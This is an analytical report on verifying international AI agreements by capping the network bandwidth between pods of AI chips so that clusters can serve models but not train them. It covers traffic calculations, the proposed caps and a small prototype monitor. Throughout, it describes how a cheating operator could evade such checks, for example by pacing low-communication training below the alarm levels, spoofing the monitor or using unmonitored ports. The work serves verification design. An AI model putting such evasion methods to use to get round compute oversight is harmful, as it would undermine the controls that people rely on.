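# Verifying that permitted AI chips and clusters stay inference-only

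## What does it mean for a cluster to be inference-only?

An inference-only cluster is a group of AI chips that can run finished AI models but cannot train new ones at any useful speed. The chips are accelerators, such as GPUs and TPUs, built for the arithmetic of AI models. Inference, or serving, means running a finished model to answer requests. Training is the far longer computation that produces the model. The same data centre can do both, according to Nokia's *AI Cluster with Backend, Frontend, and Storage Networks* (2025), a design guide for network engineers, so an operator who promises only to serve needs a way to prove it. One family of proposals limits how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Each group can still answer requests on its own, but the groups can hardly train a large model together.

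In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superhuman AI as an extinction risk. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues defend this as a compromise that keeps most of AI's benefits and makes the treaty easier to accept. They admit that a country that withdrew would still have its chips and could start training quickly, whereas rebuilding a scrapped chip industry might take a decade or more. The compromise also depends on existing models being safe to run. If one of them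 could do catastrophic harm through serving alone, the treaty would have to control serving too.

Plan A, a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, has a different goal. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the two powers moving nearly all their chips into data centres that the other side may audit, then letting AI advance under a limit that they raise together. Among other measures for these sites, the project suggests removing the network that links racks for training. The idea of limiting the links goes back to Kulp and colleagues, who in 2024 proposed a "Fixed Set" of chips that cannot easily join others. Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small prototype, described in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026). The group of people working on these proposals is small, and Scher both supervised the prototype and co-wrote the draft treaty.

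### Training and serving

A language model consists of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. To serve the model, the chips perform a forward pass, which runs the text so far through the weights to produce the next token, a word or piece of a word. They add the token to the text and repeat the process without changing the weights.

Each training step starts with the same forward pass, run on text whose continuation is already known. The chips then run a backward pass, which calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the prediction error. The result is the gradient, a list with one number for each weight. Software called the optimizer uses the gradient to adjust each weight slightly, and the next step begins.

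One copy of a large model rarely fits on one chip. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say a copy usually needs dozens to low hundreds of accelerators. These must constantly exchange intermediate results in both training and inference, but the two differ in the traffic between copies.

To finish a large training run in months, a developer runs many copies at once, each on different text. With K copies, copy number k computes its own gradient g_k, and every copy must then apply the same averaged update. In the simplest version, with η as the step size:

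new weights = old weights − η × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_K) / K

No copy can compute that average from its own text alone, so at every step each copy has to send out its gradient and receive the combined result. This operation is called an all-reduce. If the copies skip it, their weights diverge, and the developer ends up with K models that have each learned from a fraction of the data.

Copies of a model that are serving users share far less data with each other than copies in training, because a copy answering one user needs no information from a copy answering another. The text going in and out of each copy is also a small amount of data. For a model of 671 billion weights, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that training needs about 100,000 times as much traffic between copies as serving does. The proposed rule therefore leaves links fast inside a group of chips large enough to hold one copy and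 makes them slow everywhere else.

### The networks in a data centre

NVIDIA's GB200 rack holds 72 GPUs in 18 trays of four, and several networks run through it. NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture* lists the ports on each tray, and NVIDIA's reference design for the rack (NVIDIA, 2025) describes the links between the GPUs.

The scale-up network, NVLink, stays inside the rack. Each GPU has 18 links, one to each of 18 switch chips, so that any GPU can reach any other through a single switch. Accelerators that share such links and work as one serving unit form a pod. (NVIDIA itself uses "POD" for a much bigger building block of up to 1,152 GPUs.)

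The backend network, also called the east-west, scale-out or compute network, connects pods to one another and has one fast port per GPU. It mainly carries gradients, though some serving systems also use it to pass stored intermediate results between racks.

The frontend, or north-south, network connects the pods with the rest of the building and the outside world. It carries requests and model files in and answers out, and administrators use it to schedule jobs. In NVIDIA's design, the storage system, which holds datasets and saved models, puts the most traffic on this network. Other designs put storage on a separate network.

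A separate out-of-band management network connects to the small controllers that switch machines on and configure them. It is slower than the building's other networks.

The port counts give these totals for one GB200 rack:

| Network | Ports | Capacity of the rack, each way |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-up (NVLink) | 18 links per GPU | about 65 TB/s |
| Backend | 4 × 400 Gb/s per tray | 3.6 TB/s |
| Frontend, with storage | 2 × 400 Gb/s per tray | 1.8 TB/s |
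| Out-of-band management | 1 × 1 Gb/s per tray | about 2.3 GB/s |

The frontend figure matters most here because an operator who removed every backend cable would still have frontend capacity equal to half of what was removed. In the later GB300 rack, the frontend has one-eighth of the backend's capacity (0.9 against 7.2 TB/s), which is still far more than any text service needs. Even the management network could carry more than a thousand times the text that Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect a 72-GPU unit to handle. Newer hardware has more bandwidth on every path. For its current Vera Rubin rack, NVIDIA lists 216 TB/s of internal NVLink bandwidth and 32.4 TB/s of external network bandwidth, counting both directions.

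The networks don't always run on separate equipment. NVIDIA runs five logical networks on four physical ones, with storage and everyday management sharing Ethernet switches and separated only by the switches' configuration. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that data centres differ a good deal in how they separate networks, and that physical separation makes checking easier because a wire's position is stronger evidence than a packet's address.

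### The claim to be verified

In short, the operator claims that no group of more than N chips can exchange more than B bytes per second with any other group, and an inspector checks this claim.

The short form needs to be more precise before anyone could sign it. The parties have to fix the pods in advance, because a boundary through the middle of a rack would make ordinary NVLink traffic a violation. Each accelerator must belong to exactly one pod, and no pod may have more than N accelerators. The total traffic crossing each pod's boundary, over all networks, must stay below B. This total has to include traffic with storage and ordinary servers as well as with other pods. Otherwise one pod could write its gradients to a disk and another could read them back.

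For a 72-chip rack, N is 72. B is harder to choose. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used 1 MB/s on a test cluster of two machines with two GPUs each, but they estimate that a 72-GPU unit produces about 1.4 MB/s of text, so a full rack would need a somewhat higher ceiling. The parties must also agree on a measurement period. The prototype's monitor took a reading every 15 seconds, which left room for short bursts between readings, and its builders added a second alarm at 2 GB per hour. Model loading needs an exception, because a model of 671 billion weights, at one byte per weight, would take nearly eight days to enter a pod at 1 MB/s. One remedy Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest is a server, trusted by the inspector, that would check the weights and then pass them on at full speed.

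The word "can" also matters, because it makes this a claim about the chips' hardware and settings, which an inspector can in principle check on an idle machine. A monitor that raises an alarm when traffic exceeds B shows only what the chips did while it was running.

People often conflate three questions about such a limit: whether it is in place, whether it has stayed in place, and whether it prevents training. An inspector who finds no backend cables learns that the limit is in place that day. The operator could plug the cables in that evening, and only seals, cameras, logs or repeat visits would help show whether that had happened. Inspection cannot establish whether slow links prevent training, because that depends on the training algorithm. Methods already exist in which groups of chips train separately and synchronise only rarely, and a small enough training run fits inside one pod.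 *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), also distinguishes between confirming that a party obeys a technical rule and establishing that the rule achieves its purpose.

The prototype shows how easily the questions can be confused. Its results on four GPUs give some evidence that ordinary training would exceed the limit and serving would not, but almost no evidence that a hostile operator has the limit in place. The monitor is software on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin themselves call it trivial to spoof.

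Showing that a cluster is inference-only may also not be enough. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya expects that knowing only the split between training and serving will not be sufficient against covert cheating, and wants evidence that identifies each computation. An inspector cannot learn from an interconnect limit which model a pod is serving, or to whom. That may be acceptable for an agreement that only restricts training, but one that approves models one by one would need more evidence.

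### Three kinds of limit

Suppose a rack has 72 accelerators joined by fast links, plus backend and frontend ports. The agreement allows full speed inside the rack but only a few megabytes per second across its boundary. That limit could be applied in three places.

The manufacturer builds a fused limit permanently into the chip or its package. It might leave out the circuits that drive fast external links, or disable them by burning out tiny fuses in the silicon. The 72 chips then cannot send data out of the rack quickly, whatever software the operator installs. In NVIDIA's current racks, the external ports are on separate network cards, so the limit would have to restrict either the accelerator's connection to those cards or the cards themselves. A fused limit cannot be added to chips already in service.

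A firmware-locked limit uses built-in software to slow hardware that could go faster. When the rack starts up, the firmware on each of the 72 chips might set the outward ports to a low speed, or refuse to exchange data with any chip not on a list of the other 71. The manufacturer could add this limit to existing hardware with an update, if the chip's design allows it. Another update could remove it, so the limit's reliability depends heavily on who can issue updates.

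A topology limit caps a cluster's network traffic using only cables, ports, switches and settings, without changing the chips. All 72 accelerators and their ports still work at full speed, but the backend ports are unconnected, and the frontend cables run through either a switch port set to a low speed or a limiter, a device that caps the traffic on the link. An operator can install a topology limit in an existing data centre without the chipmaker's help, but a technician can undo it by connecting a spare cable.

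### Operator and inspector

The operator runs the data centre and the inspector checks it; the literature calls them the prover and the verifier. Cankaya assumes the hardest case for both. The operator is a government acting together with all its domestic companies, with some of the best hackers in the world. It has signed the agreement, admits inspectors and cooperates openly, but cheats only where it expects not to be caught. The inspector is a rival government of the same kind, which the operator suspects of using inspections to steal model weights, code and training data.

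An adversary who must stay hidden is easier to deal with than one who attacks openly. Cankaya borrows the reasoning from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell that cheating is not worthwhile when the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. Imperfect checks can meet that condition if there are enough of them. Suppose each monthly inspection has only a 5 per cent chance of noticing an illicit cable, independently of the others. An operator who leaves the cable in for two years faces about a 70 per cent chance of discovery. The chance is lower if the cheating takes only a week, or if one trick defeats every inspection, and Cankaya points out that a state can rehearse its tricks in private on a replica of the whole installation.

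A cable in the wrong port may be a violation or a technician's mistake. An operator who can always claim it was a mistake has less to fear from detection, but an inspector who treats every fault as cheating will soon destroy the agreement. The parties would need to agree beforehand on a procedure for investigating an anomaly until they can attribute it to error or malice.

Interconnect limits attract interest partly because operators fear spying. An inspector needs to know only how much data crosses a boundary, not what it says, so the operator can encrypt everything. Network taps, which copy or fingerprint the traffic, yield more evidence but raise harder secrecy problems. An interconnect limit still requires foreign inspectors on site, and Scher and colleagues expect them to need continuing physical access to the chips at first.

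Inspectors must also decide what to trust once they are inside. Cankaya proposes that guards and sensors constantly watch the perimeter, the people who enter and the inspector's own cabling, with random checks of other components. Under this proposal, neither side should trust a chip that it did not make and assemble in its own country, even after examining it. If that is right, the three kinds of limit are not equally easy to verify. An inspector can see that a cable is missing, but a fuse or a firmware lock sits inside a chip that the other side, or a company under its influence, may have designed.

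## How far apart are the traffic of training and of serving?

Two published calculations suggest that ordinary training sends between 100,000 and 1.5 million times as much data between pods as text serving does. An interconnect limit has to fall between those two levels of traffic. The limits proposed so far differ by a factor of more than 1,000, mostly because they assume different chips, kinds of serving and training methods.

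### The sum for a 671-billion-weight model

The size of a gradient is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes per value, as Avesani, Gu and colleagues explain in *The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial on training traffic. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, and two bytes per value is a common choice:

671 × 10^9 weights × 2 bytes = 1.342 TB

A pod has to send that much, and receive as much, at every training step. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider ten seconds a reasonable length for a step, which requires about 134 GB/s in each direction. The backend ports of a GB200 rack could carry the whole gradient in 0.4 seconds. A link capped at 1 MB/s would need more than 15 days.

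For serving, they start from benchmarks by the research firm SemiAnalysis, in which current hardware handles at most about 10,000 tokens per second per GPU on this model. With two bytes per token, a 72-GPU pod needs:

72 GPUs × 10,000 tokens/s × 2 bytes = 1.44 MB/s

Training therefore needs about 93,000 times as much traffic as serving, though this figure is rough. Avesani and colleagues point out that the traffic on the wires depends not only on the gradient's size but also on how the developer divides the job and how the copies combine their results. One-byte gradients would halve the training figure, and a longer step would lower it further. On the serving side, two bytes covers only the token's number in the model's vocabulary. Requests usually arrive as encrypted text with web formatting around it, which takes several times more space. It would take many adjustments of this size, combined,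 to close a gap of 93,000 times. A training method that sends much smaller gradients, much less often, could narrow the gap more.

### Thresholds that allow for cleverer training

Scher and Thiergart (2024) designed an earlier calculation around that threat in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, and a pod of 128 H100 GPUs, because Meta used 128 GPUs per copy of the model for most of its main training run. Where they had a choice, they picked assumptions that made the gap between training and serving traffic look smaller.

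The gradient is about 810 GB. To find the length of a step, they assumed that each pod processes 131,072 tokens per step, that each token costs six operations per weight, and that each GPU achieves 400 trillion operations per second:

131,072 × 6 × 405 × 10^9 ÷ (128 × 400 × 10^12) ≈ 6.2 seconds

That gives 131 GB/s in each direction. Some ways of combining gradients, such as passing them round a ring of pods, need more.

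For serving, Meta reported about 5,000 input tokens per second on 16 GPUs, or 40,000 on a pod of 128. A token takes 17 bits, enough to number every entry in Llama's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so the pod receives 85 kB/s. It sends out about 17 kB/s. Scher and Thiergart calculate a ratio of training to serving traffic of 1.5 million, compared with 93,000 for DeepSeek-R1. Nearly all of the difference comes from serving speed. They assumed about 310 tokens per second per GPU, while the later DeepSeek-R1 calculation assumed 10,000. Faster serving hardware requires a higher cap, so a cap set by treaty could become too tight within two years.

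Scher and Thiergart based their bandwidth cap on a cheating operator who compresses gradients 100-fold and exchanges them 100 times less often, rather than on ordinary training. They assumed that this operator would still need to send about 8 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s. That reduces the ratio between the bandwidth needed for training and for serving from 1.5 million to about 150. To make even this training about 100 times slower, they suggested a cap of 125 kB/s each way. They offer this figure as an illustration and call the allowance for low-communication training a large source of error.

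They also checked pipeline parallelism, which puts different layers of one model on different pods. Each pod passes on only its intermediate results for each token, which are much smaller than a gradient. Suppose an operator claims to be serving on 128 pods but is really training a single model across all of them. If each intermediate result has 5,000 values of two bytes each, a 125 kB/s link carries the results for 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the results 100-fold would raise that to 1,250 tokens per second, still about 2,000 times slower than Llama's actual training.

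### The four-GPU experiment

The main direct measurement of the difference comes from Sarbakysh and Moskvin's July 2026 prototype. They rented two machines from Microsoft Azure, each with two A100 GPUs, and joined them with a single 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. Then they ran training and serving jobs and recorded the traffic between the machines.

Two training jobs simulated a violation. One further trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, for 400 steps. The other did the same with a 3.7-billion-weight version of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The software split each model's weights across all four GPUs, so the machines had to exchange weights as well as gradients at every step.

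In the compliant jobs, Llama 2 70B generated answers of up to 1,024 tokens, Stable Diffusion XL generated 1024 × 1024-pixel images from short captions, and Wan2.2 generated five-second videos.

| Workload | Traffic between the two machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, both models | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| Text serving | about 10 kB/s on average |
| Image generation | peaks near 700 kB/s |
| Video generation | short bursts, below 1 MB/s |
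| Training with rare synchronisation | mostly none, with spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s |

Video produced less traffic than images because each clip takes so much computation that the network sits idle for long stretches. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose 1 MB/s as their limit based on these results. They conclude that a hard cap at that level would stop the training jobs from finishing in a reasonable time, although the traffic figures come from uncapped links.

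The last row of the table shows an attempt to evade the monitor with DiLoCo, a training method that rarely synchronises. The run trained Llama 3.1 8B with one exchange every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each exchange still produced a spike far above 1 MB/s, and the monitor flagged the run.

The monitor caught it because nobody had tried to hide the spikes. An operator could send the same 100 GB at 2 GB per hour, the prototype's second alarm level, and finish in about 50 hours without setting off either alarm. This would be a severe slowdown, since the ordinary version of the job moves 10 TB at 2 GB/s and takes about 80 minutes. Ordinary training would slow down much more, because moving its 10 TB at 1 MB/s would take nearly four months.

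The experiments used only four GPUs, so they also leave a lot untested. The models fit on one or two GPUs, whereas production systems spread a model across dozens and combine several ways of dividing the work. The test machines had no NVLink, and their internal connections were about 20 times slower than those in a well-equipped A100 server. The measured ratio of training to serving traffic, 100,000 or more, is close to the calculated 93,000 partly by luck, because the training job was small and unusually heavy on communication, and the serving load was light, with one request every two seconds in the text and image comparison.

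Sampling every 15 seconds also hides short bursts of traffic. A gradient exchange takes milliseconds, so the graphs show a flat line at 2 GB/s when the link was carrying rapid bursts at close to full speed. Serving traffic may have had brief peaks that the graphs average out, and a hard cap would delay those.

The monitor covered the main Ethernet card and the connections inside each machine, but not additional network cards or the management network, so an operator might be able to cheat without falsifying its reports. The experiment is decent evidence that ordinary jobs look very different from one another on a network, but it provides no evidence about operators who send traffic through an unmonitored port.

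### Why the proposed caps differ so much

Three other proposals suggest bandwidth limits. Clymer's post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests 100 kB/s per rack. An assessment of Plan A's verification measures suggests 10 MB/s per rack, relying on ChatGPT's estimate that a rack serving text sends and receives a few megabytes per second. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design from Lucid Computing, which builds verification systems, allows 125 MB/s in each direction.

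The table converts all five caps to the same unit. The last column shows how long DeepSeek-R1's 1.342 TB gradient would take to cross the boundary in one direction.

| Proposal | Pod | Cap per pod | Cap per chip | Time to send one gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer | rack equal to about 100 H100s | 0.1 MB/s | 1 kB/s | 155 days |
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | 0.125 MB/s | 1 kB/s | 124 days |
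| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 A100s | 1 MB/s | 500 kB/s | 16 days |
| Assessment of Plan A | one rack, taken as 72 GPUs | 10 MB/s | 140 kB/s | 37 hours |
| Lucid Computing | 72 GB200 GPUs | 125 MB/s | 1.7 MB/s | 3 hours |

The experiment's cap applied to only two GPUs, so it is looser per chip than the 10 MB/s proposed for a whole rack. If 72 GPUs generated images at the experiment's rate per machine, and their peaks coincided, they would produce about 25 MB/s.

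Clymer's cap comes from an average over Google's whole fleet. The post estimates that Google processed 480 trillion tokens a month on chips equal to 3 million H100s, with about 100 H100 equivalents in each rack. It then states that 12 billion tokens flow into each rack every second, which is a slip. The inputs give:

480 × 10^12 tokens per month ÷ 2.6 million seconds ≈ 185 million tokens/s

185 million tokens/s ÷ 30,000 racks ≈ 6,000 tokens/s per rack

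Twelve billion is close to the number of tokens per rack per month. The slip does not affect the cap, because the post's next figure, 20 kB/s of input per rack, fits 6,000 tokens per second at a little over three bytes each. Clymer then allows five times that amount. (The post also gives the limit once as 100 Kb/s, in kilobits, which would be eight times stricter. An agreement should state its caps in bytes.)

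The inputs are a bigger problem than the slip. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, Carson and colleagues, 2026) gives growth figures that place the 480 trillion tokens in May 2025, while Clymer's chip count is for late 2025. By May 2026 Google was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month. On an unchanged fleet, that would mean about 41,000 tokens per second per rack, or over 130 kB/s, which already exceeds the cap. Google has presumably added chips since then, which would lower the figure. But the fleet average also includes racks that were training, idle or doing other work, so a rack that only serves, at full load, needs considerably more.

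Lucid works from that full load. Its example pod serves a mixture-of-experts model with 6 trillion weights and can read at most about 450,000 input tokens per second. At four bytes of text per token, that is 1.8 MB/s, or 5 to 6 MB/s after a generous allowance for encryption, formatting and repeated requests. Inputs that are mostly images could reach 30 to 60 MB/s. Lucid roughly doubles the worst case to get 125 MB/s, averaged over 60 seconds. The analysis is AI-generated and uses hardware specifications instead of measurements.

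Lucid can use such a loose cap because its goal is narrower, which is to stop operators from training models much larger than the ones their pods serve. It combines the cap with limits on each pod's memory and random routing of requests. By Lucid's estimate, the training slowdown shrinks in proportion as the cap rises, so any extra allowance for images reduces it.

For text alone, estimates of a current rack's output agree fairly well. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume up to 10,000 tokens per second per GPU, Lucid's figures imply about 6,000, and Madhavan and colleagues model 4,000 for short prompts on a rack of 72 current GPUs. At four bytes per token, with Lucid's threefold allowance for overhead, a full rack would need between 3 and 9 MB/s. That fits within the 10 MB/s cap but not within Clymer's cap of 100 kB/s, which would carry only 47,000 tokens per second, between 6 and 16 per cent of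 the rack's capacity, even if the operator sent nothing but 17-bit token numbers. Better compression would help, and Scher and Thiergart expect that tokens can shrink to less than one bit each, but the operator would have to build the compression into every service that exchanges data with the pods.

To handle such differences, Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that the inspector propose a default of 1 to 10 megabits per second (0.125 to 1.25 MB/s), and that an operator who can show that its serving needs more negotiate a higher number. This is sensible for a voluntary scheme, but between rival governments it would give the operator a reason to design services that need a lot of bandwidth.

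### Honest traffic that strains a cap

Model loading needs an exception even under the loosest cap. At Lucid's 125 MB/s, the 6-trillion-weight model in its example would take 13 hours to enter a pod at one byte per weight. Scher and Thiergart propose network equipment that opens a fast path occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. That path would need its own safeguards, because a GB200 rack with its backend ports open at full speed could send a complete DeepSeek-R1 gradient in less than half a second. Even a short window would let pods that had been training separately for two days make one exchange. Averaging gradients requires data to flow in both directions, but loading a model only requires it to flow inwards. A fast path that worked only inwards, and carried only weights the inspector had checked, would therefore block the exchange.

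Scher and Thiergart suggest separate caps for inward and outward traffic, since a pod serving text receives more than it sends. Models that process video or the contents of a computer screen receive far more. At 1 MB/s, a pod could receive only one or two high-definition video streams, too few for a rack that serves thousands of people. Clymer's cap assumes that agents only need text. An operator that offers video analysis could get a generous inward cap and a tight outward one, so that gradients still could not leave quickly. However, a cheating operator could use the extra inward capacity to deliver updated weights.

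Image and video generation have the opposite pattern, with small requests and large results. In the four-GPU experiment, 700 kB/s at one image every two seconds is about 1.4 MB per image. Stronger compression would make the images smaller but reduce their quality somewhat.

Long conversations could also raise traffic more than these estimates allow for. Many services resend the whole conversation with each new message. A pod that has kept its KV cache (the stored intermediate results from the earlier text) can skip processing that text again, but the text still crosses the boundary. A pod that reuses 90 per cent of its input this way could take in ten times as much text for the same amount of computation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test KV caching. A gateway that stores conversations outside the pod and passes on only the new text would remove most of the extra traffic.

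The traffic from moving the KV cache itself is much harder to fit under a cap. Serving has two phases: prefill, which reads the prompt, and decode, which writes the answer one token at a time. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic and decode needs fast memory, so large operators now commonly run them on separate groups of chips. The prefill group then has to send each prompt's KV cache to the decode group.

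*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measured how quickly this data builds up. On eight H200 GPUs reading prompts of 32,000 tokens, the conventional model MiniMax-M2.5 produced about 60 Gb/s, or 7.5 GB/s. Newer hybrid designs replace most layers that store data for every token with layers whose stored state stays small. Moonshot's internal hybrid model, with a trillion weights, produced only 0.4 GB/s. In a case study combining such measurements with a model of the whole system, 32 GPUs doing prefill sent an average of 13 Gb/s, or 1.6 GB/s, to another cluster. That is a modest load for data-centre Ethernet, but 13 times Lucid's cap and 1,600 times the experiment's.

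No adjustment to the caps would let an operator split prompt reading and text generation between pods without also letting training traffic through. At 2 GB/s, DeepSeek-R1's gradient could cross between pods in 11 minutes, and a compressed gradient in seconds. The operator would have to keep both phases inside one pod, which the same measurements suggest is bearable. Moonshot's hybrid model takes 1.8 seconds to read a 32,000-token prompt and produces a cache of about 735 MB. Under Lucid's cap, sending that cache to another pod would take nearly six seconds, so it would be faster for the second pod to read the prompt again. Splitting the phases between clusters raised throughput by 54 per cent over a system built entirely of slower chips, but by only about 15 per cent at equal cost. An operator can also still divide the phases between chips within one rack.

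That will be harder if prefill and decode come to need different hardware. Madhavan and colleagues list AMD's Helios and Amazon's Trainium3 as suited to prefill and Cerebras's very large chips as suited to decode. An operator combining the two kinds would need a pod containing both, with fast links between them.

### Do large models still fit in one pod?

The scheme assumes that a pod can serve a model without fast connections to neighbouring pods. Cisco's (2025) design guide for a system built with Lenovo supports this assumption. It describes the backend network adapters as optional for pure inference but recommends at least 200 Gb/s per GPU for training and fine-tuning. Cisco sells network switches, so it has little reason to understate how much networking a customer needs.

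But the guide covers systems of 4 to 96 GPUs for ordinary businesses, in servers that hold up to eight GPUs each. A customer whose model fits in one server does not need the backend network. The advice does not apply to an older cluster of eight-GPU servers that runs a model too large for any one of them. Scher and Thiergart's pod of 128 H100s would span 16 such servers, which need a fast network between them. An inspector could not ask for every backend cable in such a cluster to be removed. The pod's boundary would run through the backend network, so someone would have to check which servers share a switch.

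The evidence that one pod is enough is stronger for rack-sized systems. Moonshot runs its trillion-weight model on eight GPUs. By Lucid's figures, a 6-trillion-weight model at one byte per weight fills less than half of the 13.5 TB of fast memory in a GB200 rack, which leaves room for KV caches.

Other research is moving towards larger groups of chips and faster links. Madhavan and colleagues describe systems that split one very long prompt across several racks, each with a full copy of the model. The racks have to exchange intermediate results over the backend network as they process the prompt. *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (2026) illustrates the speeds designers assume, with a baseline of 450 GB/s per chip inside a pod and 50 GB/s per chip between pods. Lucid's cap, the loosest of the five, allows less than 2 MB/s per chip between pods.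 A serving system that normally relied on the backend network would therefore fail under any of the five caps.

Madhavan and colleagues modelled a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 840 billion weights to estimate the benefit of faster links. They compared today's 72-GPU racks with an optical design that has four times the bandwidth and joins 1,152 GPUs into a single pod. The optical design processed short prompts up to 2.2 times faster, prompts of 128,000 tokens up to 2.9 times faster, and prompts of a million tokens up to 2.3 times faster. For future hardware, the speedup at 128,000 tokens rose to 5.7 times.

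These are simulations from Lightmatter, a company that sells optical links, and they are weaker evidence against a cap than they appear. The short-prompt job fits in one rack, so its gain comes from faster links inside the rack, which a cap would not restrict. For longer prompts, the comparison changes bandwidth and pod size together, so it cannot separate the benefit of each. Keeping a long prompt in one rack mainly makes its sender wait longer. Other racks can process other prompts in the meantime, so the data centre need not serve fewer prompts overall.

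A cap on the traffic between racks therefore looks compatible with serving text from current models at full load, although responses to very long prompts would be slower and operators would have less freedom in arranging the hardware. Newer designs give more reason to enlarge the pod than to loosen the cap. An operator could keep a strict cap around a 1,152-GPU pod and still get most of the benefit of optical links, but each pod would then have 16 times as many chips available for training within its boundary.

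## What training can still run under an intact limit?

Even if nobody tampers with the limit, an operator can still train models that fit inside one pod, adjust existing models, train across pods using methods that need only infrequent communication, and do most of the work of reinforcement learning. How much this matters depends on the agreement's purpose, since an agreement to prevent very large new models can allow some training that a freeze on AI research could not.

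### Training inside one pod

A pod that trains a model must hold the model's whole training state in memory. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026), an account of a large training run at Open Athena, gives a figure of 16 bytes per weight for a common setup. The weight and its gradient take two bytes each, and a more precise copy of the weight and the optimizer's values take the other twelve. A model of 535 billion weights therefore needs about 8.6 TB, plus room for the intermediate results of each step. A GB200 rack has 13.5 TB of memory, which can hold the training state of a model with up to about 840 billion weights.

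Time is the tighter constraint. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-weight model that volunteers trained over the internet. Each participant had at least eight B200 GPUs, which processed 30 steps of 192 texts, each 2,048 tokens long, in 20 minutes. At six operations per weight for each token, that is about 530 trillion operations per second per GPU. The table applies this speed to a 72-GPU rack and to the 1,152-GPU pod that optical links might allow.

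| Amount of training | Operations | 72-GPU rack | 1,152-GPU pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty's monitoring threshold | 10^22 | 3 days | 5 hours |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5 months | 9 days |
| Draft treaty's ban | 10^24 | 10 months | 19 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 3.3 years | 11 weeks |

A single rack with no outside connection could pass the treaty's monitoring threshold in three days. It would take most of a year to reach the banned level, and that delay offers some protection. A 1,152-GPU pod would reach the banned level in under three weeks, so the agreed pod size matters as much as the cap.

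A data centre also has many racks, and each could train a different model. Clymer argues in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* that developers could keep improving their algorithms this way, because only the results of the experiments would have to cross the boundary. A current rack would take about three months to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and which OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens, rather than the few hours Clymer imagines. In four hours, a rack could train a model of about two billion weights. Researchers test many ideas on models of that size, so the argument still holds, but an interconnect limit leaves them more room for small experiments than for large ones.

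### Fine-tuning a small share of the weights

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, for instance to teach it a skill. Developers often freeze the original weights and train only a small set of added ones. The pod then has to store gradients and optimizer values only for the added weights. If a model has a trillion weights and the developer adds a billion, the extra training state is about 16 GB, far less than the model itself takes up. Ignoring the memory needed for intermediate results, a pod that can serve a model can usually also fine-tune it this way, and no cap on traffic between pods will stop it.

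Even fine-tuning all the weights can take little compute. Lidin and colleagues turned their finished model into a chatbot by training it on 14.8 billion more tokens, 1.3 per cent of the original amount. That comes to 6.4 × 10^21 operations, which is below the treaty's monitoring threshold and would take one rack about two days. Preventing such changes under an agreement requires checking which weights a pod is running.

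### Training across pods that rarely communicate

The four-GPU experiment used DiLoCo as an evasion test. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, give the procedure. Every pod starts from the same weights and trains alone, on its own text, for H steps. It then works out how far its weights have moved:

update from one pod = weights at the last exchange − weights now

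The pods average their updates, and a second optimizer applies the average to the weights the pods started from, which produces the starting weights for the next round. This cuts total traffic by a factor of H but does not remove the bursts that revealed the method in the experiment. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces at staggered times while training continues, so the bursts mostly disappear. An alarm triggered by spikes is therefore much less useful than a hard cap.

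Covenant-72B exchanged updates every 30 steps and also compressed them. From each block of 4,096 values, a participant sent only the 64 largest, with 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position:

(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146

The participant stored the remainder and added most of it to its next update, so little information was lost for good.

For a model of a trillion weights at four bytes each, the same compression gives an update of about 27 GB. At 10 MB/s, a pod needs roughly 50 minutes to send it (46 by exact division). If each step takes ten seconds, the 30 steps between exchanges take only 5 minutes. The pod spends about nine-tenths of its time waiting, and the slowdown factor is near 10. The result changes greatly with the cap:

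| Cap per pod | Time to send one update | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 MB/s | 76 hours | about 900 |
| 1 MB/s | 7.6 hours | about 90 |
| 10 MB/s | 46 minutes | about 10 |
| 125 MB/s | under 4 minutes | 1.7, or none if pods train while sending |

Sending 27 GB every 5 minutes takes 91 MB/s, so the slowdown factor is roughly 91 divided by the cap in MB/s. A current rack serving text at full load needs between 3 and 9 MB/s, and a cap in that range slows this kind of training only 10 to 30 times. Slowing it 1,000 times would require a cap of about 0.09 MB/s, far below what the rack needs to serve text.

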